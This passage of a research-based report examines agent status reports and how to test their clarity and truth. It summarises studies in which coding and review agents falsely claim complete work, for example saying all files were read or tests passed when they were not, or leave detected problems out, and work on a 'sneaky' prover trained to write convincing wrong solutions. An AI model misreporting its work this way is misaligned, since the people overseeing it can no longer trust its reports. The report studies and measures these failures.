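Researchers call the third test counterfactual simulatability when the reader predicts how a model would respond to a changed input. In the version set out in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the reader makes the prediction once without an explanation and once with it:

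benefit of the explanation = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

The subtraction matters because people can predict some cases without an explanation. For one type of altered question, Hong and Roth's volunteers were right 82% of the time before they saw any explanation. The result also depends on which cases are chosen. Across seven ways of altering the questions, the benefit ranged from minus two points to plus six.

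Results from other experiments are mixed too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations on five models acting as readers. Ordinary explanations didn't help any of them. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because these explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper cites a positive result by Mayne and colleagues and suggests that the results may differ because the tasks did.

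Prediction is most useful to someone deciding whether to give an agent another job. The billing manager mainly needs to make one decision tonight, so the fourth test is closest to the report's purpose. It is also crude, because one choice among three options reveals little about why the manager made it, and a guess will be right a third of the time. Asking for a restatement after the decision makes up for much of this.

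### OpenAI's 45-second judges

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested whether training could make a model's work easier to check. Seventy-five people marked solutions to school maths problems as right or wrong. They had at most 45 seconds for each solution and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and made 15,983 judgements, excluding those of four judges who did no better than chance.

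OpenAI trained a model only to get the right answer. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Judges made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on solutions produced after less training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

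The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier.

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The verifier trains again, this time with the new tricks included, and the next round begins.

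Ideally, the verifier learns to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every wrong solution that a similar prover could write (soundness). The researchers aimed for an approximation of this. By the last round, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and the model solved more problems than it had at the start.

OpenAI's model gained only half as much accuracy from this training as it did when trained purely for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the difference at 60% of problems solved against 80%. Kim and Lee avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to be easy to check and is rewarded for keeping the same answer. The translator's solutions were right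 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's. A single model trained in a similar way to OpenAI's reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test the rewritten solutions on people, so nobody knows whether they are easier for a human to check.

The training may not help much with coined labels, because OpenAI's judges only needed more time, but the manager reading "Rollback via R2" is missing information. Like any grader, the verifier would help only if it hadn't seen the agent's notes. The human test is easier to reuse. People have limited time to judge a mix of good and bad work, and the testers already know the right answers.

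### When people have to accept or reject an agent's work

Two experiments from 2026 put people in a position more like the manager's. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with some knowledge of Python to get a function from a coding agent and hand it over when they were satisfied. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants left the defect in the code in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

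People were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

Seeing an obvious failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after one with failed checks, but in 1 of 11 when a task without any defect came in between. The samples are small, but the order in which people read reports could affect the result.

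*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a clearer presentation leads to better judgements. Twelve employees of a large technology company reviewed the finished work of a web-browsing agent and judged whether its answer was correct. For half the tasks, they had the usual log of steps and screenshots. For the other half, they also had a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions.

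| | Usual log | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The clearer version seems to have made people faster and more confident without making them much more accurate. The sample is too small to be sure, and many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which could have hidden a real benefit.

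Summaries look more helpful when people already know that something has gone wrong, a warning that a manager deciding whether to switch over doesn't have. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers a faulty multi-agent system to diagnose. The developers found more potential errors, with less mental effort, when they had layered summaries than when they had only basic logs.

None of these three experiments changed only the final message that a requester reads. The test below does.

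### A test for the billing report

1. **Fix the right choice.** Two people who know billing systems read the work record and decide, separately, what the manager should do. Here they should both choose to wait. Switching tonight would leave 9,600 customers without bills, and going back afterwards would lose the day's orders. For the test, suppose that the agent can add the missing customers tomorrow and that a day's delay costs little. If the two people disagree, the case isn't suitable.
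2. **Write a clearer version**, such as the one below.
3. **Find the readers.** They should be managers who have overseen similar changes but know nothing about this one. Each gets the original request, a short description of the company and one of the two versions, chosen at random.
4. **Ask for a decision.** The readers can switch tonight, wait, or ask the agent a question, which they write down. They can't change their choice later.
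5. **Record the choice, the time it took and the reader's confidence**, as a percentage chance that the choice is right.
6. **Then ask for a restatement.** What will happen to the customers, and what would going back involve?

The clearer version could read:

> I copied 2,390,400 of your 2.4 million customers. The other 9,600 have no country on file, so they are not in the new system and will not get a bill. I can add them tomorrow. If you need to switch back, I would restore last night's backup, which takes about three hours and loses today's orders. The automated tests passed, except for two that were already failing on and off before I started. You can switch over tonight.

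The last sentence is bad advice, but the original also ends with "OK to flip". If only one version gave the go-ahead, that could explain any difference in the readers' choices. Because both versions give it, readers have to understand the report well enough to overrule the go-ahead.

The main result is the share of readers who choose anything other than waiting. Switching and asking should also be reported separately, because a manager who asks what "skip-nulls" means loses a few minutes, while one who switches may lose the company $288,000 a month. The written questions also show which words confused readers.

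A reader who always waits would score perfectly on this case, so the test needs a second case in which the agent copied every customer and switching is the right decision. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the cases tested. On difficult questions, seeing a model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

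### How many readers it takes

The number of readers depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. The annotators who worked with Jiang and colleagues failed 52% of agents' original replies and 32% of rewritten ones, so a fall of that size is a reasonable target. Testers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. They also usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The standard formula for comparing two percentages then gives the number of readers for each version:

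n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.42 × 0.58) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48 + 0.32 × 0.68)]² / (0.52 − 0.32)² ≈ 95

Here 0.42 is the average of the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The test therefore needs 190 managers for the first case, and another 190 if different managers read the second case.

The test may need more readers, because those annotators judged whether they could read a reply, and better readability may have a smaller effect on decisions. Detecting a fall from 52% to 42% would take about 390 readers per version.

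The formula also assumes that every judgement is independent. If each manager reads five reports, a cautious one may choose to wait every time, and those five answers tell the tester less than answers from five different people would. The usual correction multiplies the number of judgements by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of reports per reader and r measures how similar one reader's judgements are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five reports and an r of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so each version needs 171 judgements. That is more judgements but only 35 readers.

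*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists several ways to arrange such a test. Readers can keep one version throughout, switch versions partway, or get a random version for each task. In any of these designs, no reader should see both versions of the same case, since the first would reveal the answer.

Using several reports also makes the result more general. Testing even a thousand people on the billing report would show only how well people understand that report. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task.

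Few teams can find 190 managers to test a report on. Five are enough to discover a serious problem, but not to compare two versions reliably. If a report leads half of its readers to the wrong choice, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one of five readers will make that choice.

### How such a test can mislead

Software engineers are often the easiest readers to recruit, but they know what "flakes" are and may be suspicious of "skip-nulls". In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference, so experience with agents is no substitute for knowledge of the field. People who helped try out the test shouldn't take part in it either, because they already know about the missing customers.

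A question can reveal the very fact that the report didn't make clear. For example, "How many customers will not get a bill?" reveals that some won't, while "What will happen on the next billing day?" avoids giving that away. Even a neutral question can make people reread the report more carefully than they otherwise would, so readers decide what to do before they see any questions.

A study's setting can also make people unusually careful. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks. Participants have nothing else to do and may expect a trick, while a real manager might read the report between two meetings. Testers could put the report in an inbox with ten other messages that need answers.

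Well-presented work may also discourage checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced work such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in the rest, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

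Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished. It also suggests that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, or that users may have tested an app or shown a draft to a colleague outside the conversation. The analysis didn't compare polished work with rough work of the same kind, so it can't show that polish was the cause.

To check this, the billing test could include a third version that is just as clear but false: "I copied all 2.4 million customers. You can switch over tonight." Every reader could open the work record with one click, and the tester would note which readers did so before they decided. If readers of the two clear versions opened it less often than readers of the original, clearer writing would have made them less likely to catch a false report.

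## Checking that a clear report is also true

Suppose someone asks a model to rewrite the billing report in plain English, and it produces this invented message:

> The move to the new billing system is finished, and all the automated tests passed. A few incomplete records still need tidying up. If anything goes wrong, we can switch back. You can switch over tonight.

The rewritten message is worse than the original, even though the manager knows every word and a reader model would probably pass it. "~0.4% dropped" was obscure, but the word "dropped" might have made the manager ask what was missing, and "tidying up" gives them no reason to ask. A team that measured only clarity would count this rewrite as an improvement, so it needs to check faithfulness at the same time.

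### From opaque to false

Reports that fail the requester range from accurate but unclear, to literally true but misleading, to false. The unclear example below is from the invented billing report. The other two are from real reports by agents that had to review the 221 files of a payments service and decide whether the service was ready for release.

| Kind of report | What the agent wrote | What the agent had done |
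|---|---|---|
| Accurate but opaque | "Rollback via R2" | Planned to restore last night's backup if necessary |
| Literally true but misleading | "I enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" | Compiled all 221 files but opened only 136 |
| False | "I read all 221 modules" | Opened 175 files |

An evaluator first compares each statement with the work record. If any statement is wrong, the report is false. If they are all right, the evaluator writes down what a reasonable reader would conclude from the whole report and checks that too. For example, someone who reads "compiled all 221 modules" in a review will probably assume that the agent read them, but compiling a file translates it for the computer without showing the agent what is in it. If what the reader would conclude is also correct, the only remaining question is whether the requester can understand the report.

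An unclear report can also be false. Nobody can check "v3-b green" until they know what "v3-b" is, so the evaluator may have to work out what a report means before checking whether it is true.

### Files the agents never opened

The reports on the payments service come from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents five jobs: two security reviews, the release decision, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on 519 documents. They used neutral prompts and asked the agents to describe the scope of their review. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

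The researchers recorded every tool call, so they could see which files had reached the model. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs.

The agent's report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't mention that the review was incomplete in another 27.5%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% to 96% across the 12 models, five of which are shown in the table.

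| Model | False claim of a complete review | Gap not mentioned | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

An evaluator who looked only for false statements would think Grok-4.6 was by far the most honest of these models, but it does worse than Claude Opus 5 when omissions also count.

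The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each job. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more (77%), but their readers at least knew it was incomplete.

In a further test with six models, the researchers either required agents to share the reading with helper agents or prohibited it. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 without helpers to 195 of 600 with them. A larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading with helpers (94% against 81%), but because there were far fewer of them, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. Completing more reviews therefore reduced misleading reports, even though the agents were no more candid about gaps.

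These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thorough reading, mostly by trying them out on Claude Opus, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged what the reports claimed. It gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of the incomplete runs, which shows that it was consistent, but not that it was right. The test for false claims was also too lenient in one respect. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent covered less than half of the lines, but it could still claim to have read everything without the researchers counting the claim as false.

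### Misreporting in real work

False reports also turn up in ordinary use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such moments, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. Because this percentage is a share of objections, it doesn't show how many sessions contained a false report, and it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed.

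Misreporting grew as a share of problems between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems of all kinds became less frequent. But when Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents built into code editors and agents run from a command line, the growth wasn't statistically significant in either group. Misreporting was more common among the command-line agents, which accounted for a larger share of the later sessions, so some of the growth may come from that shift.

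*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 randomly sampled reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Of these, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. The paper also examines 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the code discarded every instruction it should have run. Sorting out a problem like this took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user.

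*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that across about 5,100 sessions, an agent's final message referred to an average of 9.4% of its actions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. These omissions aren't misleading in themselves, because a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. More worryingly, when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. The researchers compared only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so this doesn't prove that any particular statement was false. But it is a good reason to check a report against the log rather than the plan.

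These three studies all used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions mostly from Claude Code, so they are not independent confirmations.

Agents can also notice a problem and leave it out of the report. Jiang and colleagues mention a study of whether agents disclose problems in their work, *Language Models Are "Insecure" Reporters* by Huang and colleagues (2026). *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) gives figures for one such problem, where a file loads in place of standard software with the same name. Agents ran the wrong code in 62 trials. They showed some awareness of the risk in 46 of these but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports, and some of those reports falsely denied that the code had run.

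*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected users' accounts of delegated work going wrong. Of the 6,623 failures identified in Reddit posts, 679 (10.3%) were "execution misrepresentation", where an agent misreports what it did. People choose what to post, so this figure can't show how often agents misreport their work. In a survey, 73 experienced users rated execution misrepresentation among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice. If it is hard to notice, counts based on complaints are too low.

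### Checking a report claim by claim

The following procedure works for a person or a model with access to the work record.

1. Split the report into claims, each stating one fact, before opening the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the claim first, which stops the checker from adjusting it to fit the evidence. Status labels are claims too, so an outdated "READY" is an error.
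2. Match each claim to a step in the record. For an action, such as "I replaced the form", find the step that did it. For a result, such as "the form works", find the step that tested it.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or impossible to decide. The agent has to correct a contradicted claim, but an unsupported one may be true, so it can run the missing test or admit that it hasn't.
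4. Go through the record for failures, skipped steps and results that the requester needs, and look for each of them in the report.
5. Compare the wording of each warning with the seriousness of the problem.
6. List errors, omissions and softened problems separately.

Applied to the rewritten billing report, the procedure gives this:

| What the manager reads | What the record contains | Finding |
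|---|---|---|
| "The move … is finished" | The agent didn't copy 9,600 customers | Error |
| "all the automated tests passed" | Two tests failed on and off | Error |
| "A few incomplete records still need tidying up" | 9,600 customers will not get a bill | Softened problem |
| "we can switch back" | Switching back takes three hours and loses the day's orders | Omission |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a report containing the sentence "All tests pass", although the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. A hurried checker might see the names of the tests in the log and accept the claim.

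Jiang and colleagues used a checker model that produces the same three lists, but they left the softened problems out of their published count. Their figure of 1.41 errors and omissions per ordinary reply therefore doesn't cover them, and neither does their finding that rewriting lowered the count. A rewrite could change "9,600 customers will not get a bill" to "a few records need tidying up" without necessarily raising the count.

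Their checker also read the agent's own context, cut to the last 120,000 characters if it was longer. If the agent wrote something false in a compaction summary and repeated it in the report, the checker could take the summary as proof. The original log is safer to use because the software records it and the agent can't rewrite it.

A claim can match the log and still be false, for example if an agent correctly quotes a web page that is wrong. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of agents on financial tasks, therefore judges separately whether the record supports a claim and whether the claim is true.

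Models vary widely as checkers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether logs supported claims. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%. Yang and colleagues got much better results with GPT-6 Astra. They instructed it to identify the claims, compare each with the record and look for the kinds of error they had found earlier. It reached an F1 score of 93, about 13 points higher than when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The instructions evidently matter, but a team should still compare any checker's judgments with those of people reading the team's own reports.

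Reviewers who don't have time to check everything should start with reports of complete success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failing or only partly finishing conflicted with it. These numbers are small, but agents have little reason to invent a failure. Software can also speed up checking. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a tool that links an agent's claims to the steps and files that support them.

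### Asking the agent to audit itself

Having the agent check its own claims before it reports would take less work. Anthropic's guide to prompting Claude Fable 5 includes a sample instruction for the model to "audit each claim against a tool result from this session" and to admit when it has skipped a step or not verified something. Anthropic reports that the instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in its tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

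The guide doesn't disclose how many tasks Anthropic used, how often the model fabricated reports with and without the instruction, what counted as fabricated, or who made that judgment. So nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate fell from 50% to 1% or from 3% to almost nothing. The instruction is still easy to try, and it calls for the right behavior.

The audit may work less well against omissions. The agent that "compiled all 221 modules" had a tool result to prove it, so its claim would pass the audit. If an agent never opened a file, it would have no tool result to remind it of the gap. Smyth and colleagues' five jobs would be a good test of the audit, since Claude Fable 5 made so many false claims on them.

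A remedy that works on one kind of task may also fail on another. Smyth and colleagues note that after an earlier model made false claims about its actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

According to Anthropic's guide, a separate model with a fresh context tends to check work better than the model that did it. For a decision like the manager's, an independent check is worth the extra cost.

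### Inspecting the work instead

One could object that if agents' reports are so unreliable, people should ignore them and look at the work instead. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, take roughly this position. They tell students to inspect the code changes and the evidence that the changes work, and to decide before the agent starts what evidence they will accept. Programmers should follow this advice, because a false statement in the report doesn't change the code.

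But inspecting the work doesn't always show whether the report is true. When an agent reviews 240 proofs and finds nothing wrong, it produces only a report, with no changed code to inspect. The only ways to find out whether the agent read the proofs are to study its log or read the proofs oneself. Even people who can read code miss things in it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, they missed most of the hidden defects.

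The billing manager can't read the code or the log. Mittal and colleagues point out that users currently have to trust the agent's account or inspect the record themselves, which is cumbersome. They suggest that the software should provide evidence such as screenshots or short replays. This evidence should come from the system, not the agent, because the agent might show only the parts that went well.

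People who can't inspect the work can still test its results. The manager, for example, can look up the number of customers in the old and new billing systems, and would find 2,400,000 in one and 2,390,400 in the other.

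## Writing and repairing reports

The agent could have told the billing manager in one sentence what they learn by comparing the customer totals in the two systems. Developers can instruct an agent to write that sentence, or have a second model add it. Both help, but in tests by Jiang and colleagues, about a third of replies still failed after the best single fix.

### What each remedy achieves

Jiang and colleagues compared remedies at 256 points where an agent had replied, 32 for each of their eight models. They gave priority to replies that followed a compaction or began a later session. At each point, they kept the earlier work fixed and had the model write its reply again under each condition. The reader model judged the replies, and the checker model counted errors and omissions.

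| Remedy | Extra cost | Replies that failed | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 52% | – | 1.41 |
| Standing notice about the reader | Two sentences in the general instructions | 50% | 2.7 (−5.2 to 11.2) | 1.34 |
| List of requirements at the moment of reporting | One short message | 43% | 9.8 (3.0 to 16.8) | 1.07 |
| Separate writing pass with the same list | A new conversation that rereads the work record | 42% | 10.2 (2.3 to 18.1) | 1.16 |
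| Rewrite by a second model | A call to another model, which reads the record and the reply | 36% | 16.8 (10.1 to 24.2) | 1.13 |

The notice went into the system prompt, the general instructions that a model receives before any request. It told the agent that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's replies. The notice made no clear difference overall, though some models did worse with it and others did better. Adding it raised Claude Opus 5's failures from 23 to 27 of 32 replies, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 21 to 14. With so few replies, these changes could easily be due to chance.

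The agent received the list of requirements just before writing its reply. The list repeated the notice, then required the reply to answer the latest message first and to include what the agent had done, the result, the next step, where to check the evidence, and a definition of any name the user hadn't seen. Seven of the eight models failed less often with the list. Claude Opus 5's failure rate fell most, from 72% to 53%, while MiniMax M3's failures rose from 17 to 19.

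In the experiment, the researchers already knew where each reply would begin. Ordinary software often can't detect that an agent has finished until the agent writes a message without a tool call. The software can then hold that message back, send the agent the requirements, and show the requester the second attempt. This requires one more reply from the agent. Alternatively, the software can attach the requirements to every batch of tool results. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a test feature that does this with temporary messages, so that the model reads only the newest copy.

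In a separate writing pass, the model writes the reply in a new conversation from the requester context and the work record. Combining this pass with the list of requirements worked about as well as using the list alone. The difference was 0.4 points, with an interval from about −7 to 7.5, so the extra call seems hard to justify.

### Rewriting by a second model

Jiang and colleagues rewrote the replies with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that a company can run on its own computers. The model received the request, the work record and the finished reply, and rewrote the reply once to meet the same requirements. Claude Opus 5 had written that "read_file truncates at ~8k characters", and the rewrite called `read_file` "the file-viewing tool". Rewriting is useful when nobody can change the agent's instructions, or when the reply already exists.

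Five human annotators confirmed the improvement. At 83 of the points, they judged either the original reply or its rewrite, without knowing that there were two versions. On average, 52% of the annotators who saw an original failed it, compared with 32% for the rewrites, a difference of 20 percentage points (interval about 10 to 32).

Rewriting didn't help GLM-5.3, which had 19 failures out of 32 both before and after, though the list of requirements had cut its failures to 15. For MiniMax M3, the list didn't help, but rewriting cut failures from 17 to 9. Teams should therefore try both remedies on their own agent before choosing one. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the two together, which would mean rewriting replies that an agent had already written to the requirements.

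Rewriting can also spoil a good reply. At the 83 points, the reader model failed 42 originals and 31 rewrites. It failed the original and passed the rewrite at 21 points, so it must have passed the original and failed the rewrite at ten. Some of those ten may be the reader model's mistakes, but they suggest rewriting only the replies that fail. That policy would leave only the 21 points where both versions failed, or 25%, compared with 37% when every reply is rewritten. This estimate is optimistic because the same model would choose the replies to rewrite and then score the results.

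### Choosing among several drafts

An agent can also write several replies and let the reader model pick one it accepts. Jiang and colleagues tried this at 100 points with a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The success rates below are the percentage of points with at least one usable reply, meaning one that the reader model accepted twice.

| Drafts | Ordinary replies | Separate pass with requirements |
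|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 81% | 97% |

The model could evidently write a usable reply at almost every point, though often not on the first try. Some points were much harder than others. If every draft had an independent 52% chance of success, four drafts would include a usable one 95% of the time (1 − 0.48⁴), but the actual figure was 84%.

No annotators judged the chosen drafts, but people would probably accept fewer than 97% of them. The reader model sometimes passes a draft that people would fail, and picking from 16 drafts gives it 16 chances to make that mistake. Checking each of the 16 drafts twice takes 64 calls, because each verdict needs two calls, though software could stop at the first acceptable draft. A draft that the reader model accepts can still be false, so the chosen draft also needs to be checked against the work record.

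### Why a list may work better than a description

A notice about the reader leaves the model to work out the consequences. To apply the notice to "Rollback via R2", the agent has to consider how the phrase would read to someone who didn't know what R2 was. People are bad at this, as the students who had seen the actual earnings showed in the experiment by Camerer and colleagues. Models may be bad at it too. Christian and Mazor (2026), cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that telling a model to ignore information did not stop the information from influencing its judgements.

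"Define any name they have not seen" is an easier instruction to follow because the agent can compare each name in its draft with the conversation and explain the ones that are missing. "Answer their latest message first" is also easier because it requires a particular sentence in a particular place.

The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the two instructions also differed in position. The notice was at the start of the context, possibly tens of thousands of tokens before the reply, while the list was right next to the reply. Jiang and colleagues compared each condition with the default but give no interval for the difference between the notice and the list. A fairer test would put the notice at the end and the list in the system prompt. Until someone runs that test, a developer who can only change the system prompt should still include the list, since adding it takes little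 effort.

### Whether clearer replies are less true

Jiang and colleagues found that replies had fewer errors and omissions on average with the list of requirements or after a rewrite. The average reply had 0.73 errors by default, 0.53 with the list and 0.54 after a rewrite. For omissions, the averages were 0.68, 0.54 and 0.59. By contrast, *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj and colleagues, 2022), which they cite, found that simplifying a text introduced factual errors and omissions.

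The work record probably explains the difference. A system that simplifies a text usually has only the text, so it can't recover a missing fact or check a doubtful one. The second model in this study had the record and an instruction to use only facts from it. If a company gives a second model only the agent's reply, that model can't recover or check facts either. It might rewrite "Rollback via R2" as "We can undo the changes one by one", which describes R1, the agent's other method.

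The improvement is also modest, since replies still averaged more than one error or omission after either remedy. Jiang and colleagues compared the reader model's verdicts with people's but report no such comparison for the checker model. The counts are therefore better evidence that the remedies did no obvious harm than of how accurate the replies were.

### What developers advise

Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 includes text on readability that developers can paste into an agent's instructions. According to that text, the first sentence of a report should answer "what happened" or "what did you find", and the supporting detail should follow. The agent should shorten a report by dropping details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, and write the rest in full sentences.

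An agent can shorten a report by leaving details out or by compressing them. Suppose it tries to upload 40 product photos, switches servers halfway and fails to upload two of the photos. A compressed report might read "38/40 up, 2 fail, A→B after t/o". A selective one would read "Two of your 40 product photos did not upload." The selective report is about as short, and the shop owner can understand it because the agent has left out the servers.

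Anthropic allows shorthand between tool calls, where the agent is in effect writing notes to itself. For the final message, Anthropic tells the agent to assume the reader doesn't know its working vocabulary and to "leave it behind unless you re-introduce it". The agent should also explain each file or other identifier in plain language.

For messages the user needs before the final report, Anthropic suggests a `send_to_user` tool. The agent passes a message to the tool, and the application shows it to the user exactly as written while the agent keeps working. The model rarely uses the tool unless the system prompt includes instructions on when to use it. The agent should use it only for messages the user needs early, not for every intermediate thought.

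According to the later guide to Claude Fable 5.1, the model reports too little during long jobs. Its last message may cover only the final step, so Anthropic recommends asking for a closing recap that makes sense to someone who reads nothing else. Anthropic also advises developers to look for old instructions that tell the model to save its findings for the end. If the application hides command output, developers are advised to tell the model so and ask it to put anything the user needs in the reply. Because this notice about the reader also tells the model what to do, it may be more effective than the one Jiang and colleagues tested.

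OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* similarly warns that after a long task, the final answer can contain shorthand left over from the model's reasoning or picked up from other agents. Its sample instruction tells the model to treat the answer as the user's first look at the work and to write it afresh, without paraphrasing its reasoning. One reason OpenAI gives is that its applications collapse the earlier updates when the final answer appears, so a reader may never see an update in which the model explained a name. Developers can also add a tool that lets the agent ask questions during a job and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answers. The billing agent could have used one to ask about the customers with no country on file.

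OpenAI's advice on length has changed. A sample prompt for GPT-5.1, an older model, limited replies to two concise sentences. *Using GPT-5.6* warns that "be concise" can make replies too brief, and recommends naming what a short answer must keep: the conclusion, the evidence for it, any important caveat and the next action. It recommends cutting introductions, repetition and general reassurance first. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' list, this one includes caveats.

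A requester who can't change the system prompt could combine these ideas in the request itself. The wording below is untested:

> When you report back, assume I have read only this conversation. Start with the answer to my question. Then tell me what you did, anything that could change my decision, what you need from me, and how I can check the result. Describe things in plain words instead of using names you made up.

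### Which advice has public evidence

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports putting the answer first and defining unfamiliar names, but it tested them only as parts of a list, so their separate effects are unknown. The developers' guides give no results for their readability instructions, for shortening reports by leaving things out, or for the `send_to_user` tool. Anthropic reports a result for its instruction to audit claims, but gives no figures. Two competing companies giving the same advice is decent evidence that their models have the same problem, but much weaker evidence that the advice solves it.

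Developers also have reason to keep their instructions short. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. OpenAI reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests. But tests that score only code can't show whether the agent's reports got worse. Outsiders can't easily check whether reporting instructions were removed, because Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its consumer apps but not that of Claude Code, as Willison (2026) notes. Anyone who trims a prompt should compare the agent's replies before and after, as well as its task scores.

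### Homemade fixes

mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* collects several remedies that users have devised, from a Reddit discussion and from the website's own attempts. It gives no measurements, but the failures it reports are informative.

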